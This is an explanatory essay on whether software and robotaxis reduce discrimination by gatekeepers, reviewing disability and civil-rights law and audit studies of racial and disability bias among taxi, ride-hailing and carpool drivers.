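# Can AI Remove Human Discrimination, or Does It Only Encode It Differently?

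## What discrimination by a gatekeeper is and how it is measured

A gatekeeper is a person or system whose decision gives or denies someone a service, a job, a loan or release from jail. A gatekeeper discriminates when it treats people worse because of race, disability or another legally protected trait, or when it applies a rule that shuts them out without good reason. For most of the history of civil-rights law, gatekeepers were people, such as landlords, employers and taxi drivers. Software now makes some of these decisions entirely and many others in part, and people disagree about how this affects unequal treatment.

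The Justice Department's complaint *United States of America v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025) describes an alleged incident involving Ryan Dour, who is blind and travels with a guide dog, and a driver for the ride-hailing app Uber. Dour was standing at his pickup spot and called out the driver's name as the driver approached. The driver allegedly rolled down the window, looked at Dour and the dog, and drove away seconds later. The complaint includes screenshots of the incident.

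Waymo runs robotaxis, which are cars for hire with no human driver. Its rider rules promise that service animals are "always welcome", and no driver can refuse them. US disability law counts a dog as a service animal only if it has learned a particular job that helps with its owner's disability, so emotional support dogs do not qualify. But the robotaxis have no ramp. Waymo refers people who cannot ride in them to wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which have a ramp or lift and let a person travel seated in the wheelchair. According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, humans drive these vehicles, and riders in Las Vegas have to telephone a local cab company to get one. Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned Nevada's authorities over the arrangement in August 2026, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist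 Claims* (2026).

Some people conclude from cases like these that software removes bias by removing the biased chooser. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* recalls, with some bitterness, years of promises that self-driving cars would bring disabled travellers spontaneous, on-demand transport. Others conclude that software carries the bias on in another form. In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2016) asked whether ride-hailing was eliminating taxi drivers' public refusal to stop for Black passengers or only replacing it with a private swipe on a screen. Neither view quite fits the robotaxi's missing ramp, because the exclusion came from somebody's choice of vehicle rather than from a prejudiced driver.

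### Direct discrimination, disparate impact and failure to accommodate

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. For example, a driver might cancel a ride because the passenger's name sounds Black, or pull away because the passenger walks with a limp.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates the test with a stockroom employer who hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants must first identify the rule and show that it causes a substantial gap between groups; a statistical gap alone is not enough. Under federal employment regulations, a gap is generally substantial if a group's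 selection rate is below 80 percent of the most selected group's. If 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants pass, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below that threshold. The employer may then show that the job requires the rule, perhaps because workers must reach high shelves. The applicants can still win by proposing a less discriminatory way to meet the same need, such as step stools.

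One example is the requirement to have a credit card to use ride-hailing services. Ge and colleagues noted press reports that people without one, who are more likely to have low incomes and to belong to minorities, could not use the services. Whether this is disparate impact in the full sense depends on the later steps, where a company might answer that cashless payment protects drivers from robbery and a challenger might propose prepaid cards.

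Failure to accommodate means refusing to make a reasonable change to a rule or service when a disabled person needs that change to use the service. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) makes this a form of discrimination, and its Title III extends the duty to private businesses, including transport companies. The Justice Department alleged that Uber drivers refused to let passengers with mobility impairments sit in the front seat when they needed to. A driver who makes every rider sit in the back applies the same rule to everyone, but that rule excludes riders who can only get into the front.

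This category matters most for disability because identical treatment can itself exclude people. Hiding a person's race from a gatekeeper removes the usual means of direct racial discrimination, but hiding a disability may leave the gatekeeper unable to serve someone who needs different treatment. Software is good at treating people uniformly, so it is a promising remedy when drivers cancel rides because of a passenger's name, but a poor one when a disabled rider needs the front seat.

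The categories overlap. Uber charged a fee to passengers who took longer than two minutes to get into the car. The Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* explains that disabled riders might need longer because they have to take apart and stow a wheelchair or, if they are blind, walk carefully to the car. The fee could be seen as a neutral rule with a disparate impact, but the government sued over it as a failure to make a reasonable modification.

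According to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), the duty does not require a company to "fundamentally alter" its service, and the ADA does not require any company to buy accessible cars. A fleet of robotaxis without ramps can therefore shut out wheelchair users and still comply with federal law, so discrimination in the moral sense is broader here than discrimination in the legal sense.

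The legal standing of disparate impact is also changing. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was dropping its disparate-impact civil-rights regulations, which are part of its wider civil-rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The same week, Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment conflict with Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. Their opinion does not bind courts or change the statute, as the National Law Review noted. The ADA separately bans criteria "that have the effect of discrimination on the basis of disability".

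### Dislike and guesswork

Economists classify direct discrimination by its cause. In taste-based discrimination, an idea from Gary Becker's work in the 1950s, the gatekeeper dislikes a group and will give up money to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, the gatekeeper may have no such dislike but uses group membership to guess what an individual is like.

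Phelps's version has a simple form. An employer sees a test score that measures ability imperfectly, and combines it with what the employer believes about the applicant's group:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own score} + (1-w) \times \text{group average}$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the score. Suppose two applicants both score 80, the employer believes their groups average 70 and 60, and *w* is one half. The employer's estimates are then 75 and 70. The employer treats two people with identical scores differently, without any dislike and even if the averages are accurate, which they may well not be.

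Both causes seem to be present in the allegations against Uber drivers. One driver called a deaf-blind woman's guide dog "filthy" and demanded that she and the dog get out. Others asked Ryan Honick, who has cerebral palsy, whether his service dog would vomit in the car or attack them. They were guessing about a trained dog from what they had experienced or heard of untrained ones. The distinction makes little practical difference to the rider, and a driver who guesses has no better legal excuse than one who hates dogs.

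The distinction between dislike and guesswork does matter a good deal for what automation can do. Dislike affects a decision only if someone acts on it, so removing the human decision-maker should remove it at that point in the process. Guesswork can remain, because a program that predicts how a person will behave from the records of similar people is also guessing. Better information about the individual raises *w*, so the prediction relies less on the group average. This is probably the best general argument for letting software judge people, though better information doesn't help the rider whose problem is a missing ramp.

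### How an audit study works

Gatekeepers seldom announce that they discriminate, so researchers test them. An audit study is a field experiment in which matched or randomly assigned testers differ only in the trait being studied. Civic groups and researchers in the United States began such work in the 1940s and 1950s, and large housing audits followed in the 1970s (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*). Many later studies were correspondence studies, in which researchers send out invented applications that differ only in one detail, such as the name. The best-known one, by Bertrand and Mullainathan, found that applications with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

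Ge and colleagues used both approaches to study ride-hailing. In Seattle, they hired Black and white students, gave them identical phones on the same carrier, and randomly assigned them to fixed routes. In Boston, each tester booked rides under two names, one white-sounding and one distinctively Black. Screenshots recorded the times of request, acceptance, pickup and arrival, so the team could distinguish delays in accepting a ride from delays in reaching the passenger.

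Black riders in a city might wait longer than white riders because they live where fewer drivers work, or because they travel at busier hours. Assigning routes to testers at random addresses these explanations, since both groups then face the same streets and traffic on average. A gap too large to be chance must then come from whatever signal of the trait the driver saw. That signal may convey more than the trait itself, as when a first name suggests class as well as race. Some scholars also object that race is not an attribute that can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same.

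Even a very good audit cannot establish motive or the share of people who are biased. A cancellation looks the same on the tester's phone whether the driver acted out of dislike or guesswork. If drivers cancel on one set of names five percentage points more often than on another, about one driver in twenty may be refusing every rider with the first set of names, or all drivers may be slightly more likely to cancel on them. Vecchione and colleagues borrow the phrase "villainy without villains" from earlier historians of the method to describe studies in which different gatekeepers see different testers. Such studies can document discrimination in a market but cannot identify who discriminated.

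Audits also cover only one stage of a longer process. Of more than 100 hiring audits in one review that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Testers also go where researchers send them, so audits miss people who have given up trying. Dour avoids Uber as much as he can. Teresa Speck, another rider in the government's complaint, mostly relies on her brother for lifts and leaves her guide dog at home when she has to use the app. A count of refusals misses both riders on the days they do not ask, so it could fall because drivers have improved or because riders have stopped trying.

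Some of this is easier with software, because an auditor can put thousands of cases to one identifiable system. But many programs that screen people never receive race or sex as an input, so the auditor has no single field to vary. Most audits of algorithms therefore measure disparate impact by comparing how real groups fare, and their results hold only for populations like the one the auditor used. Comparing identical testers doesn't work for failure to accommodate, because the same service can be usable for one person and not for another. If two riders are sent the same car and only one can get in, inspecting the door is enough to establish the problem without an experiment.

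### Where exclusion can enter a ride

| Point in the ride | How someone gets shut out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Service area | Drivers avoid a neighbourhood, or the company does not serve it | Driver or company |
| Acceptance | A driver passes over the request | Driver |
| Cancellation | A driver accepts, learns who the rider is, and cancels | Driver |
| Refusal at the kerb | A driver arrives, sees a dog or a wheelchair, and leaves | Driver |
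| Price and fees | The rider pays for a longer route, a slow boarding or dog hair | Driver or company |
| Physical fit | The vehicle has no ramp, or no room for the rider's equipment | Whoever chose the vehicle |

The separation matters because a remedy at one point can shift discrimination to another. Ge and colleagues suggested that apps replace names and photos with numbers, but noted that drivers could still discriminate by choosing which neighbourhoods to work in.

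The app may record a refusal as something else, which also matters for measurement. After Michael May gave notice of his guide dog, a driver in Honolulu allegedly stopped short of the pickup point and did not cancel, so May could not request another car. Another driver told Honick that he regularly reports riders with service animals as absent from the pickup point. Those refusals would appear in the company's data as passenger no-shows.

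### Four things that people call AI

Much of the argument about AI and access runs together technologies that affect different rows of that table.

Matching software pairs riders with drivers, adjusts prices to demand, and automatically assigns a new driver after a cancellation, which is called rematching. The driver can still refuse a rider, but the software controls how much the driver knows when deciding and how much time the rider loses after a refusal.

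A fixed automated rule is an instruction that somebody wrote and a computer applies to everyone, like the two-minute limit on boarding. Uber also capped the credits a rider's account could hold, and the Justice Department alleged that customer service staff would not lift the cap to repay disabled riders for improper charges. Such a rule does not learn, usually involves no ill will, and has no exceptions unless somebody writes them.

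A developer trains a model on past cases, and the model finds patterns that predict the outcome. The main worry is the proxy, a permitted piece of data, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, that carries information about a protected trait. Vecchione and colleagues cite an abandoned Amazon recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing phrases like "women's chess club captain". Such phrases indicated the applicant's sex, so the tool did not need a separate field for it. Deleting every proxy is hard because the same item can be relevant to the decision. A gap in employment may reflect rusty skills, an illness, or both.

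Driverless vehicles use trained models to perceive the road and steer, but removing the driver affects access more. There is no driver to ignore a request, cancel because of a passenger's name or drive away on seeing a dog. The company still sets the service area and fees and chooses the vehicle.

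## How taxi and ride-hailing drivers treat different passengers

How much passengers could gain from removing the driver depends on how often drivers refuse them and what happens to them afterwards. Testers documented refusals by taxi drivers long before ride-hailing existed. The Equal Rights Center (2011), a civil-rights organisation in Washington, reported a 36 percent rate of discrimination against African Americans seeking taxis there in 2003. In a later test, people who phoned for a taxi from an address in Northwest Washington were 14 times more likely to get one than people who called from Southeast.

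Taxis drive past white passengers too, so the rate at which they pass Black passengers is most informative when testers of both races try the same streets. Ge and colleagues ran such a test in downtown Seattle, where Black and white students hailed taxis and counted the empty ones that went by. The first taxi stopped nearly 60 percent of the time for white students and less than 20 percent of the time for Black students. White students never saw more than four taxis pass before one stopped, while Black students saw six or seven pass in a fifth of cases. The gap is too large to be chance, but its exact size is very uncertain because there were only 36 hails in all.

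### Waits in Seattle and cancellations in Boston

In the main Seattle experiment, students booked 581 trips through UberX (Uber's standard service), its rival Lyft, and Flywheel, an app for booking ordinary taxis. Before each request, the apps predicted similar waits for Black and white students, which suggests that neither group was travelling from worse places or at worse times. Yet Black students waited about 30 percent longer for an UberX car, or 35 percent longer on the highest estimate. The simple averages were 316 seconds for Black students and 240 for white students. On Lyft both groups waited an average of 284 seconds, and on Flywheel their averages were only three seconds apart. Drivers also took longer to accept Black students' requests on UberX and Lyft, but only by a few seconds.

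The study's design left room for other explanations. It compared different students of each race, so a difference in their habits, such as pausing before taking a screenshot, could look like a racial gap. Drivers who did not expect a Black passenger might have spent longer looking for them at the kerb. White men also made more trips than Black men on a downtown route where cars were probably plentiful. The biggest weakness was that the students had no clear instructions to log cancellations. The researchers suspected that some Uber drivers were accepting requests and then cancelling after seeing the passenger's name, but could not check.

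The Boston experiment was designed with that suspicion in mind. Each of the eight students could plausibly pass as Black or white and booked under both a Black-sounding and a white-sounding name, so the researchers could now compare the same student's results under each name. Testing ran from November 2015 to March 2016 and stopped early, at 911 requests, after Uber closed accounts the students were using.

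UberX drivers cancelled 10.1 percent of requests made under Black-sounding names and 4.9 percent of those made under white-sounding names. The gap was wider for men's names (11.2 versus 4.5 percent) than for women's (8.4 versus 5.4 percent). On Lyft, the names made no meaningful difference to cancellations.

Drivers cancelled only 66 requests across both apps, so finer breakdowns are shaky and much less reliable than the overall doubling. The extra cancellations against men with Black-sounding names were concentrated in thinly populated areas, where the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher, and there was no gap elsewhere. The working paper describes this in one place as more than a tripling and in another as more than four times the rate for white men, while Ge and colleagues put it at nearly five times in the public trial registry. They registered the study in October 2016, months after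 the Boston testing had ended, so the entry cannot show that they planned this comparison before seeing the data.

The longer waits found in Seattle did not appear in Boston, which looks odd if drivers were cancelling more. This may be partly because the working paper's analysis of waits left out 46 trips on which a driver had already cancelled, where a delay should show up. Even including those trips might hardly change the average. If a cancellation adds four minutes to a passenger's wait, five extra cancellations per hundred requests add only 12 seconds to the average. The researchers calculated that detecting a 5 percent change in waits (about 14 seconds on Seattle's UberX average) would have taken roughly 1,700 observations.

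The abstract of the journal version, *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), describes only the Boston experiment. It reports that a Black-sounding name doubles the probability that an Uber driver will accept a ride and then cancel after seeing the name, but that the extra cancellations do not lead to measurably longer waits. The 30 percent figure for waiting therefore rests on the earlier working paper and on one city.

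The Boston students also found that drivers took women about 5 percent farther than men on comparable trips. Some women reported chatty drivers who went through the same intersection more than once. A later audit in Los Angeles found no such difference.

### When the driver learns the name

At the time of these experiments, a Lyft driver saw the passenger's name and photograph along with the request. An Uber driver saw only the passenger's location and star rating at first, and learned the name after accepting.

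A Lyft driver who did not want a Black passenger could therefore ignore the request. The passenger would not see this, and the app would offer the request to another driver within seconds. An Uber driver had to accept first and then cancel, which the passenger could see and which caused a longer delay. If Uber had sent the request to the nearest car, the replacement would probably come from farther away. This would explain why the Black students in Seattle waited longer for UberX cars but not for Lyft ones, though Ge and colleagues call the difference an open question and suggest that the companies may also have matched drivers differently.

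An audit of cancellations counts only the refusals that passengers can see on their phones, so the lack of a gap in Lyft's cancellations is not evidence that Lyft drivers treated the names alike. In Seattle, Black students' Lyft requests took longer to be accepted, which is consistent with some drivers passing them over.

The Flywheel result is harder to interpret. Black and white students waited equally long, possibly because the app showed drivers no photographs. But its drivers had chosen to use an app, and the taxi drivers most inclined to discriminate may have preferred the street, where they could see who was hailing them.

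Some Boston drivers refused passengers by accepting a request and then, without cancelling, staying where they were or driving off in the opposite direction. The researchers told students to give up after 20 minutes and count the request as a cancellation.

### Taxis and apps side by side in Los Angeles

The Seattle and Boston experiments included too few street hails to establish whether apps were better or worse than taxis. *Ridehail Revolution* (Brown, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the two. Eighteen students travelled back and forth between two sites about two miles apart, one in a richer, mostly white area and the other where a majority-Black neighbourhood meets a majority-Hispanic one. They made 1,704 requests over nine weeks between October and December 2017: 646 on Lyft, 624 on Uber and 434 by telephone to taxi companies. The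 students were all in their twenties or aged 30, wore plain clothes and had passenger ratings of at least 4.5 stars.

| Service | Requests cancelled, Black riders | Requests cancelled, white riders | Extra wait for Black riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 26% | 14% | 10 min 30 s |
| Uber | 6% | 2% | 52 s |
| Lyft | 7% | 3% | 1 min 4 s |

After adjusting for rush hour and taxi company, Brown estimated the gap in cancellations at 11 percentage points for taxis and 4 points for each app. The Lyft gap could be due to chance. The extra waits were statistically significant on all three services, though the taxi estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to almost 15 minutes. Asian and Hispanic riders fared about as well as white riders overall.

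I don't think the table shows that app drivers were less prejudiced than taxi drivers.

 

The ratio of Black to white cancellations was no lower on the apps than in taxis. The Uber figures also rest on very few cancellations, roughly ten for Black riders and five for white riders. Besides drivers' own choices, taxi "cancellations" included unanswered phone calls, dispatchers who had no car to send and taxis that failed to come within an hour, and Brown could not separate the dispatchers' part from the drivers'.

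A cancellation clearly had worse consequences with a taxi than with Uber or Lyft. When an Uber or Lyft driver cancelled, the app automatically put the request back in the pool and assigned a new driver 18 seconds later on average. Taxi companies had no such step, and students often heard 20 to 40 minutes after calling that no taxi was available after all. Nearly one in five taxi requests never produced a ride.

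Only four of about 1,270 app requests failed. The dissertation's breakdown implies that about 50 ran into trouble of any kind, and that roughly nine in ten of those still ended in a trip, a far better rate than a taxi caller could expect. In *The Equalizer*, a summary of the research in Transfers Magazine, Brown writes that riders still reached their destinations in 99.7 percent of "canceled" app trips, but that figure is the share of all app requests that ended in a trip.

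All four failures were on Lyft, and in at least some of them the driver accepted the request and then drove away from the student without cancelling. The passenger can't be matched with a new driver until someone cancels the ride. Drivers had a reason to leave that to the passenger, because Lyft paid bonuses that depended on a driver's acceptance rate, which fell if the driver cancelled but not if the passenger did.

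Faster service for everyone also accounts for part of the smaller racial gap in waiting times on the apps. The average wait was 5.6 minutes on the apps and 24.3 minutes for taxis. But the gap was smaller in percentage terms too. Black students waited about 50 percent longer than white students for a taxi, about 20 percent longer for a Lyft and 15 percent longer for an Uber. Brown suggests that cashless payment helped, because it removes drivers' fear of an unpaid fare. Two taxi drivers in the audit demanded cash up front, both from Black men, and one said other passengers had cheated him at the same stop. The audit did not test the effect of payment separately, so Brown's explanation remains a plausible guess.

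The Los Angeles results only partly support the explanation based on when drivers learn the passenger's name. Black students waited seven seconds longer than white students for a Lyft driver to accept, as that explanation predicts. But they also waited four seconds longer on Uber, whose drivers had not yet seen a name, and Brown has no explanation for this. The students used their own names because both companies forbid impersonation, and some of those names gave little hint of race. This makes the audit more realistic than Boston's, but it also makes the names a weaker signal of race.

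The taxi figures probably make the service look better than it normally is, because drivers began to recognise the route and some parked nearby to wait for the next student. Taxis failed to arrive within an hour for 15 percent of requests in October but only about 6 percent in December. The audit also covered just two places, in daytime and early evening, with young passengers who had good ratings.

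### Drivers who avoid whole neighbourhoods

Drivers can also discriminate before anyone asks for a ride, by avoiding certain neighbourhoods. Audits that compare how drivers treat individual passengers miss this, because every tester at a given corner faces the same shortage of cars. *The Supply Side of Discrimination*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper on where Boston taxi drivers chose to work, attributes part of the unequal service between neighbourhoods to drivers' guesses about what they would earn there. Drivers avoided areas less as they gained experience and could better predict their earnings. There was limited evidence that they stayed away out of plain dislike.

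Apps remove some of this guesswork by telling drivers where passengers are. Brown obtained Lyft's records of all trips, about 6.3 million, that began or ended in Los Angeles County over three months in autumn 2016. The trips reached census tracts that were home to 99.8 percent of the county's population. That is a weak test, because a single trip was enough for a tract to count. More tellingly, Transfers Magazine reports no sign that poorer or majority-Black neighbourhoods got less service once other characteristics were accounted for, and their residents took more Lyft trips per person. Use was highest where the fewest households owned cars.

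Residents of majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer trips. Brown suggests that some lacked smartphones or bank accounts, or already shared cars with family and neighbours. The records contain only trips that happened, so they cannot show whether this explains the difference.

### Passengers with guide dogs and wheelchairs

Fewer audits have covered disabled passengers, but they have found high rates of discrimination. In spring 2010 the Equal Rights Center ran 30 tests in Washington in which a blind person with a service dog and a second person without one tried to hail taxis from the same side of a block. Drivers discriminated against the blind tester in 60% of the tests, according to the center's *Report Finds Taxicabs Discriminating Against 60% of Individuals with Service Dogs* (2010). Disability Scoop's *Taxis In Nation’s Capital Less Than Accommodating* reports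 that taxis drove past the blind tester in half the tests, and that in three more the driver stopped but announced an illegal extra charge for the dog. Because drivers could choose between two people, the test measures preference, and a blind passenger alone on the block might have done somewhat better. A later test by the television station WUSA9 found that Washington taxis discriminated against disabled riders nearly half the time, according to HuffPost's *D.C. Taxis Discriminate Against People With Disabilities Nearly Half The Time*.

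More recent tests include ride-hailing. In New South Wales, Australia, the state regulator, the Point to Point Transport Commissioner, works with the charity Guide Dogs NSW/ACT on covert operations against drivers who refuse assistance animals. The commissioner reports that ride-hailing drivers cancelled as they approached, while taxi drivers refused passengers at ranks, and that operations during 2024 caught six drivers, who were each fined A$1,000. The operations are designed to catch offenders, and without a count of the drivers who behaved properly, they don't show how often drivers refuse.

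The most careful experiment on disability examined carpooling in Hungary, in which private drivers offer spare seats on journeys between towns. For *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits (2023) sent 1,005 ride requests from invented male profiles in October and November 2021. Some profiles had Roma names and faces. In others, the passenger mentioned a wheelchair that would go in the boot and said he needed no help.

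A driver might turn down a wheelchair user only because the wheelchair takes up space. To rule this out, passengers in the comparison group mentioned a large item of similar size. Drivers approved 70 percent of requests from the comparison group, 56 percent from wheelchair users and 52 percent from Roma passengers. The difference between wheelchair users and Roma passengers could be due to chance. At those rates, a passenger in the comparison group would need about 1.4 requests on average to get a ride, a wheelchair user 1.8 and a Roma passenger 1.9.

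Drivers ignored requests from Roma passengers more often than requests from others. They usually answered wheelchair users, and wrote them longer messages than they wrote to anyone else, averaging 130 characters against 93 for the comparison group. In a separate survey, 398 Hungarian car users rated their willingness to share a ride with disabled people at 75 out of 100 and with Roma people at 50. Simonovits and colleagues conclude that dislike alone cannot explain the results, since drivers turned away wheelchair users about as often as Roma passengers despite the warmer attitudes toward disabled people. They suggest that drivers refused wheelchair users out of pity and Roma passengers out of contempt.

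They also argue that guesswork did not cause the gaps, because adding good reviews to a profile did not narrow them. This is less convincing, because the reviews only described someone as good company. A driver who was guessing how long a wheelchair user would take to get into the car, or whether he would need help after all, would still have had to guess. In practice, a courteous driver may still refuse a disabled passenger.

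Other carpooling experiments have found similar treatment of ethnic minorities. *No matter what the name, we're all the same?* (Abramova, 2022) reviews a German study in which drivers accepted passengers with German names more often than those with Turkish names, and an earlier Hungarian study in which Arab men had the lowest approval rate of the groups tested.

### Human discretion and the cost of a refusal

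The audits show that when drivers can choose their passengers, some discriminate against Black, Roma or disabled people. Most drivers in the app experiments did not. In Boston, for example, about nine in ten UberX requests under Black-sounding names went ahead with the first driver. The Uber and Lyft results date from 2015 to 2017 and depend on what each app showed drivers then, so they are poor estimates of refusal rates today, though they are better evidence of how a refusal delays a passenger.

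Suppose that each driver refuses a passenger with probability *r*, independently of the others, and that each refusal costs the passenger *c* minutes. The average delay before someone accepts is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times c$$

If drivers refuse a passenger 10 percent of the time and each refusal adds four minutes, the average delay is about 27 seconds. If they refuse 50 percent of the time, and only on arrival after a ten-minute wait, the average delay is ten minutes. Rematching can keep the time lost small when a driver cancels early because of a name. It helps much less when a driver pulls up, sees a blind passenger's dog and leaves, because the passenger has already waited and the next driver may do the same.

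## What changes when the app hides names, shows ratings or finds a new driver

Even when an app lets drivers choose their passengers, what it shows them affects how often they refuse, and how quickly it finds another driver determines how long each refusal delays the passenger. The app therefore takes over part of the driver's role in controlling access to rides.

### Hiding the passenger until the driver accepts

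After early reports of bias, ride-hailing companies removed clues to race and gender from the screen where drivers first see a request. *When transparency fails* (Mejia and Parker, 2021) tested the effect of this change in Washington in autumn 2018. Mejia and Parker made about 3,200 requests on one large platform, using names and profile pictures that suggested Black or white passengers. Some pictures had a rainbow filter to signal support for LGBT rights.

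Drivers treated all requests alike at first because they could not see who was asking. After they accepted and saw the passenger's picture, they cancelled on about 8 percent of minority passengers and 3 percent of white ones, according to Indiana University's summary, *Racial and LGBT bias persists in ridesharing drivers despite mitigation efforts* (2020). They also cancelled more often on passengers whose pictures had a rainbow filter, regardless of race, but cancelled on men and women at about the same rate.

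Mejia and Parker's *Online Appendix for “When Transparency Fails”* describes a smaller run from the year before and gives the raw counts. A computer program requested rides from the same Metro stop to the same airport, always with a passenger rating of 4.8. If a driver accepted and did not cancel within three minutes, the program cancelled the ride, and the driver received a fee of $5 to $10.

| Passenger's apparent race | Drivers' cancellations, off-peak | Drivers' cancellations, peak hours |
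|---|---|---|
| White | 13 of 395 (3.3%) | 12 of 393 (3.1%) |
| Black | 32 of 388 (8.2%) | 18 of 391 (4.6%) |

Peak hours could have widened or narrowed the gap. Fares are higher, so a driver loses more money by turning a passenger down, but there are also more passengers to choose from. In both years drivers cancelled less on Black passengers at peak times. This fits Becker's account of dislike, which predicts that fewer people avoid a group when doing so costs more. In 2018 the higher fares did not help passengers with the rainbow filter in the same way. Different drivers working the rush hour may also explain the pattern, but the researchers could not check this directly because ethics rules barred them from recording anything about the drivers.

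The appendix marks the remaining gap at peak hours as highly significant, but 18 cancellations against 12 could easily be chance. The effect of the rainbow filter in that first run, 24 cancellations against 21 off-peak, could easily be chance too. The 2018 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and used two names for each group. The 2017 run also had a three-minute limit, while cars were typically about six minutes away, so it missed drivers who would have pulled up, looked at the passenger and left.

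Hiding the name seems to have turned some silent refusals into cancellations. Parker told American University that the change solved the delay in matching, but that "all it really does is make this cancellation thing a more salient problem".

Passengers may be worse off as a result, since drivers who cancelled in the 2017 run took nearly two minutes to do so. But Mejia and Parker did not test the old screen alongside the new one, so their experiments cannot show whether hiding the name reduced total refusals or only changed when they happened.

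Drivers could also cancel with few if any consequences, according to *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018), a study of posts on a drivers' forum. It found that some experienced drivers used cancellations to avoid certain areas and kinds of passengers. In one post, a passenger complained that a driver had wasted his time, ignored his calls and then charged him the cancellation fee.

Mejia and Parker propose penalizing drivers for biased cancellations, for instance by moving them down the queue for new requests. A milder option would be to award badges to drivers who rarely cancel on minority passengers. A company is better placed to identify biased drivers than an outside auditor, who usually sees each driver only once, but it would have to infer passengers' race from names or pictures. Mejia doubts that companies will adopt such measures unprompted, because they need to keep drivers as well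 as passengers.

### Making the passenger's rating more prominent

Another approach is to give drivers a reason to rely less on the name. Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in Uber's app in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*. The trial's public registration, Knittel's *Using information to curb racial discrimination* (2024), covers 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle from September to November 2018. Each driver made 100 to 1,000 trips, so the trial was far larger than any of the audits.

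The standard screen showed drivers a map, the distance to the passenger, any surge pricing and the passenger's rating, but showed the passenger's name only after they accepted. A computer randomly assigned the drivers to three equal groups. One group kept this screen, another saw the rating in larger type and a different colour, and the third saw the passenger's name from the start.

On the standard screen, drivers were more likely to cancel the more strongly a passenger's name was associated with African Americans. The larger rating eliminated this pattern. Showing the name earlier had little clear effect on cancellations.

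The larger type added no new information, since the app already showed the rating. Presumably some drivers had overlooked it and were guessing from the name instead. In terms of Phelps's formula, they began to give more weight to the individual's score and less to the group average. This suggests that much of the gap on Uber came from guesswork, because a driver who simply disliked Black passengers would have little reason to change his mind when the rating became easier to see.

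Unlike the Boston audit, the trial used real passengers with their own names, who may have differed in where and when they travelled. Those differences could partly explain the gap on the standard screen, although random assignment makes the comparison between screens fair. Displaying the rating in a larger size might also lead drivers to decline low-rated passengers, which would not count as a cancellation. The researchers also recorded acceptances, which would reveal such a shift.

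Two of the six investigators worked for Uber, which had an interest in finding that a change of font could solve the problem. The team registered the trial almost six years after it ended, so the registration cannot show which comparisons they had planned. The registration also omits the smallest effect the trial could detect, which makes the weak result for early names hard to interpret.

In both the Uber trial and the Washington experiment, which took place in the same autumn, drivers cancelled more on Black passengers after learning who they were. The Washington gap persisted even though every passenger in the 2017 run had a rating of 4.8, which is odd if good ratings reassure drivers. One possible reason is that Washington drivers saw a photograph as well as a name, and a face may be harder to ignore. Uber drivers never see a photograph, according to Transfers Magazine. The Washington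 platform also didn't make the rating especially prominent.

The result of showing names early is harder to reconcile with the idea that timing explains the difference between Uber and Lyft. If it did, showing Uber drivers the name at once should have let biased drivers silently pass over Black passengers, so their cancellations should have fallen. Perhaps drivers have so little time to respond that they look only at the distance and the price, or perhaps timing matters less than the Seattle and Boston results suggested. Either way, hiding the name until acceptance looks like a poor remedy on its own. Displaying the rating in a larger size is easy to add and more promising, but the evidence for it comes from a single trial.

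### Bias in the ratings themselves

A more prominent rating helps only if the rating is fair. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly 70,000 observations from a home-services platform that replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down. According to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, white workers averaged 4.79 stars under the old scale and non-white workers averaged 4.72. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work.

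After the change, both groups received the top rating about 95 percent of the time and the pay gap disappeared. The researchers think a slightly prejudiced customer can give four stars and still feel generous, but would find it harder to call good work bad. The simpler scale lost little detail because 85 percent of customers were already giving five stars, according to Murray, writing for Rice University's business school. The study covered only male workers. Uber drivers also rate passengers with stars, so a passenger's rating could pass one driver's slight prejudice on to the next.

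Even so, reviews can do much to correct bad guesses about drivers. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied the carpooling platform BlaBlaCar in France, where passengers choose drivers after seeing their names, photographs and reviews. New drivers from ethnic minorities earned 11.6 percent less than similar drivers from the majority, but the gap became small and statistically insignificant after about twenty reviews. Data from a 2018 rail strike helped show that the reviews narrowed the gap. Drivers who happened to travel on strike days filled more seats and collected reviews faster. Their later revenue rose, and the increase was 61 percent larger for minority drivers.

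Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected a new minority driver to deliver a ride worth 3.06 out of 5, but then rated the actual ride 4.92 on average. Passengers had greatly underestimated the average quality of these drivers. To correct this belief, new minority drivers set their first prices 7.2 percent below the most profitable short-run level, compared with 4.7 percent for other newcomers.

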